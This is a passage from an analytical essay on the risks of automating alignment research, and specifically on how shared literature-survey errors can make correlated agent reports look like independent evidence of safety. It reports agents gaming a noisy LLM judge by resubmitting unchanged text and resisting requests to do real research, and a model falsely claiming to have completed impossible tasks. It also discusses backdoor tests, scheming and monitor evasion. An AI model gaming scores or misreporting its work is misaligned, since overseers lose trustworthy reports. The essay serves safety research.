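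The second project was about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off in a model. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests and made real progress. Arcadia Impact considered this its most successful run. But the agents increasingly described their work in private shorthand, until people struggled to follow what they had done. Checking novelty would then be difficult, because a reader has to understand a method before comparing it with earlier work.

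The third project was the closest to a literature review. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and an LLM judge scored each version. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. When the team asked them to do better research, they kept trying to raise the score instead. The assignment may have encouraged this, since it specified the conclusion in advance.

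Arcadia Impact repeated the third project with a different Claude model and got much the same result. Without being told to, agents in both runs examined the same safety-testing software, calculated how much of its code Claude had written, and used that figure as their main evidence. Readers could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, when related models had made the same choice.

The team also found that people can overlook good work. The researcher had dismissed the repeated run as worthless, but the check-ins showed that one agent had begun collecting and analysing Alignment Forum posts after restarting with a fresh memory. It went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

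## How review errors could distort a safety assessment

Developers may eventually use automated alignment research to decide whether a new model is safe to deploy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this research could persuade developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. They do not single out literature reviews, but their argument helps explain why a small mistake in a review could matter a great deal.

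### The argument

In one plan for assessing AI safety, agents that people already trust study a more capable successor and help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is reassuring, developers deploy the successor, which then helps assess the next model.

The first premise is that much of this work is hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they run honesty tests or experiments on weaker models and judge how much they can infer about the powerful one. This judgement has no clear criteria, and people are systematically bad at it. Bowkis and colleagues list working out the implications of a research paper as another task without clear criteria, so the problem extends to literature review.

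Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones. If people reward research that looks right, training removes only the errors they notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to a model that it is being tested. Agents may also write more than anyone can read, or use arguments that people can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they support their prediction that this will change with arguments rather than measurements.

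The third premise is that the errors are shared. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and the papers they write often use the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but if the theory is wrong, that one error undermines all ten, and anyone who treated them as independent would have been far too confident.

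Finally, alignment researchers have no safe way to discover such a mistake. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an aether after experiments contradicted it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a trading AI, which a company can test with real money at some financial risk. A mistaken safety assessment, however, might be discovered only after the developer had deployed a dangerous model.

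### How one error could become three reports

A shared literature survey would be an easy way for agents to acquire the same error. In the invented example, Halvorsen and Idowu's monitor caught a little over half of the cheating in sixty transcripts they had written themselves. Suppose Castellano and Wu found that coding agents usually evade the monitor once they know about it. A developer now wants to know whether it can safely deploy a new coding agent:

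1. A librarian agent misses Castellano and Wu's preprint. It writes in the shared survey that Halvorsen and Idowu's monitor "catches coding agents that cheat".
2. Three research agents read the entry. One uses the monitor to count how often the new model cheats, another to clean its training data, and the third to estimate the risk of deployment.
3. All three report that the risk is low.
4. An assessor sees three reports that agree and treats each one as independent evidence.

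Every reference in these reports could be real and correctly formatted, and the reports might not look alike. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models mathematically how errors spread between agents, counts an agent as having adopted an error if it uses the error as a premise, even if it never repeats the wording.

There is plenty of evidence for the first step, though little of it comes from alignment research. Earlier sections described how search systems miss relevant papers and how often citations fail to support the text. An omission could be serious. For example, the best proposals for reducing deception in Anthropic's study used consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with or without pressure. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Africa and Mani found that such training can reinforce a model's existing misaligned tendencies. If a survey left that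 paper out, agents might recommend the method without checking for this problem.

Agents can also lose a contrary result after finding it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicting figures in sets of business and legal documents. They asked three models to write reports on any problems, working either alone or as a lead agent with workers. When the lead had to delegate all the reading, the workers together read both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the lead received both in only 24.4%. The final reports flagged 13.2% of the conflicts, while a single agent flagged 16.2% despite reading both figures less often.

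The loss was worst when different workers had read the two figures. In those cases, teams flagged 10.0% of the conflicts, and a single agent flagged 18.9%. When one worker had read both figures, teams did better than the single agent, flagging 34.2% of the conflicts compared with 22.5%. Anthropic's librarians also divide up the literature, so a method and the evidence against it could end up in different entries. Unlike Zhang's lead agents, Anthropic's research agents can read the whole survey and search the web themselves.

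The second step is partly documented, since Anthropic's research agents all read one survey. Whether they would believe a false entry in it can only be inferred from other tasks. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that GPT-5's error rate on factual questions rose from 17.6% to 41.6% under the influence of a group of agents. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that research agents often accept an attractive ready-made answer instead of checking the underlying records. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents kept relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it was gone. That agent was deliberately deceptive, though, and an innocent mistake may be less persuasive.

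The best evidence for the fourth step comes from medicine, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a trial report and two later papers, and asked which of the two came from an independent trial. It answered correctly all ten times in each of three cases. When a separate task required it to combine the report with the later paper from the same trial, it counted that paper as independent confirmation all five times in each case. The model could recognise a shared source when asked, but didn't account for it when weighing the evidence. Three cases are a small sample, and the other models gave mixed results.

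No study cited here traces a literature error from an alignment survey to a safety assessment. Each step is plausible, but how often they would all occur is unknown.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that deployment is safe. Each report favours safety 4 to 1, meaning that such a report is four times as likely to appear if deployment is safe as if it isn't. For independent reports, the assessor can multiply the odds:

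4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 64/65 ≈ 98.5%

If all three reports rest entirely on one source, the second and third add no evidence. The odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The chance that deployment is unsafe is therefore 20%, thirteen times the 1.5% the assessor calculated.

Even the 80% figure holds only if the source is sound and the survey is complete. If the cited paper does not support the claim at all, the reports provide no evidence and the probability goes back to 50%. It also goes back to 50% if the paper supports the claim but the survey missed an equally strong result against it, because 4 to 1 in favour and 4 to 1 against cancel out.

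Most reports fall somewhere between independent and identical. For k reports with normally distributed errors and a correlation of ρ between each pair, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give this formula:

effective number of independent reports = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Raising 4 to the power of that number gives the combined odds for reports that all favour safety equally:

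| Correlation (ρ) | Three reports are worth | Odds of safety | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Adding more reports doesn't solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reports provide less evidence than two independent ones, so the probability of safety never rises above 94%. An assessor who treated ten of them as independent would put the odds at more than a million to one in favor of safety.

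Nobody knows how strongly errors in alignment reports are correlated. The closest measurements are of LLM judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. If errors in the example's three reports were as correlated as the judges' errors, the probability of safety would be about 88%.

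*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided only about two independent votes on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. This supports the claim that AI errors are more alike than human ones, although these tasks are much simpler than judging alignment research.

A single correlation can also be misleading because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on this being impossible could fail at once.

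### Can experiments catch the mistake?

A year earlier, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) made the case for optimism. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which researchers can repeat an experiment, test what its explanation predicts and compare the results with other data. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Carlsmith also expects a lot of effort to go into automating at least some sciences, such as biology, which would require solving similar evaluation problems. Automated researchers could also run many experiments on methods for checking AI work.

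Experiments would catch some errors in a literature review. If the developer tested the monitor on agents that knew about it, the failure would show up whether or not anyone had read Castellano and Wu. But when nobody thinks to run such a test, the reason is often that the review missed the relevant paper.

Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. The essay puts safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) partly in this category, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that the difficulty lies in such judgements. They differ more on how much reliable experiments can help with them. Carlsmith hopes that building automated researchers as good as top human experts won't require major conceptual advances,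 while Bowkis and colleagues find important judgements even in experiments that seem routine.

Anthropic's system avoids some of these judgements by using benchmarks. In a blog post on the work, Anthropic replies to Bowkis and colleagues that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. This is a good answer for what the benchmark measures. But people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score implies about a deployed model, and they may rely on the literature for both. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and describe their tests as proxies.

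People overstated and miscopied sources long before they had language models, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share biases. A fair comparison would measure how many errors remain after review in surveys written by people and by agents, and how many of those errors appear in several reports. Even if agents made fewer errors than people, one survey that every agent reads could do more damage than separate human reviews with different omissions.

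### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have two teams of agents write surveys without seeing each other's work. Anthropic's librarians instead read the survey before adding to it, to avoid duplicating entries. A second survey would need few resources, and comparing the two would give a rough estimate of how many papers both had missed. If one team found 40 relevant papers and the other 35, with 28 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. The teams have found 47 between them, so about three are missing. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same papers.

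Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. Using different databases and a human searcher would probably add more independence than another frontier model, at a higher price.

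Assessors can also trace each claim to its original data, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the "evidence root". Two articles that repeat one press release have the same root, while two separate experiments have different ones. In each of two further cases in Krishna and colleagues' work, telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial cut double counting from four answers in five to none, and the model still credited the independent trial.

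However, a rule to count each source once can discard useful information. Shao and colleagues tested it on 2,976 simulated problems with known correct probabilities. In some of these, several reports carried the same source label but made independent errors, so each one added information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities for these problems without the rule, but when told to use it, they did so and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Assessors therefore need to check what each report adds as well as where it came from. This takes longer, and real reports don't come with a stated correlation.

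Safety engineers sometimes draw these dependencies as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links each conclusion to the evidence behind it and attaches probabilities to the links. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using this method, but it can include only the dependencies that someone has noticed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *automated alignment is harder than you think* has been building a simpler display of the assumptions and datasets that several projects share, but hasn't yet found a version that is useful in practice.

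Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the lead agent should be allowed to read the sources itself. When it had to delegate all the reading, the reports flagged 13.2% of the conflicts. Letting it choose whether to delegate raised that to 24.2% at about the same cost, though most conflicts were still not flagged.

Breaking an assessment into smaller questions makes some of the answers easy to check. Someone who knows little about monitoring can confirm that Halvorsen and Idowu used sixty transcripts. But deciding whether those transcripts resemble the new model's behaviour still takes judgement, and someone has to combine the answers, which are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods for supervising AI through smaller tasks do not handle that combination well.

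One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score those studies on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but if the original research missed Castellano and Wu's work, the condensed version could also omit it and still score perfectly.

Human audits are expensive because, like peer review, they need experts. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the company's Co-Scientist research agent, warns that one invented claim deep in a long report can invalidate all of it. Checking all of the 8,000 or so references in Anthropic's mini-papers would cost about $200,000, assuming ten minutes per reference and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers.

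Checking a random sample of 300 references would cost $7,500. If every reference in the sample was sound, the auditors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the total were bad. That could still leave dozens of bad references, and one of them might support the claim that the whole assessment depends on. Auditors should begin with the shared survey and the claims that the most reports rely on, then sample the rest. They also need to run their own searches for missing papers.

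Developers can test the audit by planting errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team, with help from other agents, tries to find them. The planted errors should include false references, a missing contrary result, and several reports with the same hidden source. If the reviewers find only 12 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing real ones too. A high score would be less informative, because the real errors may be ones that neither team would think to plant.
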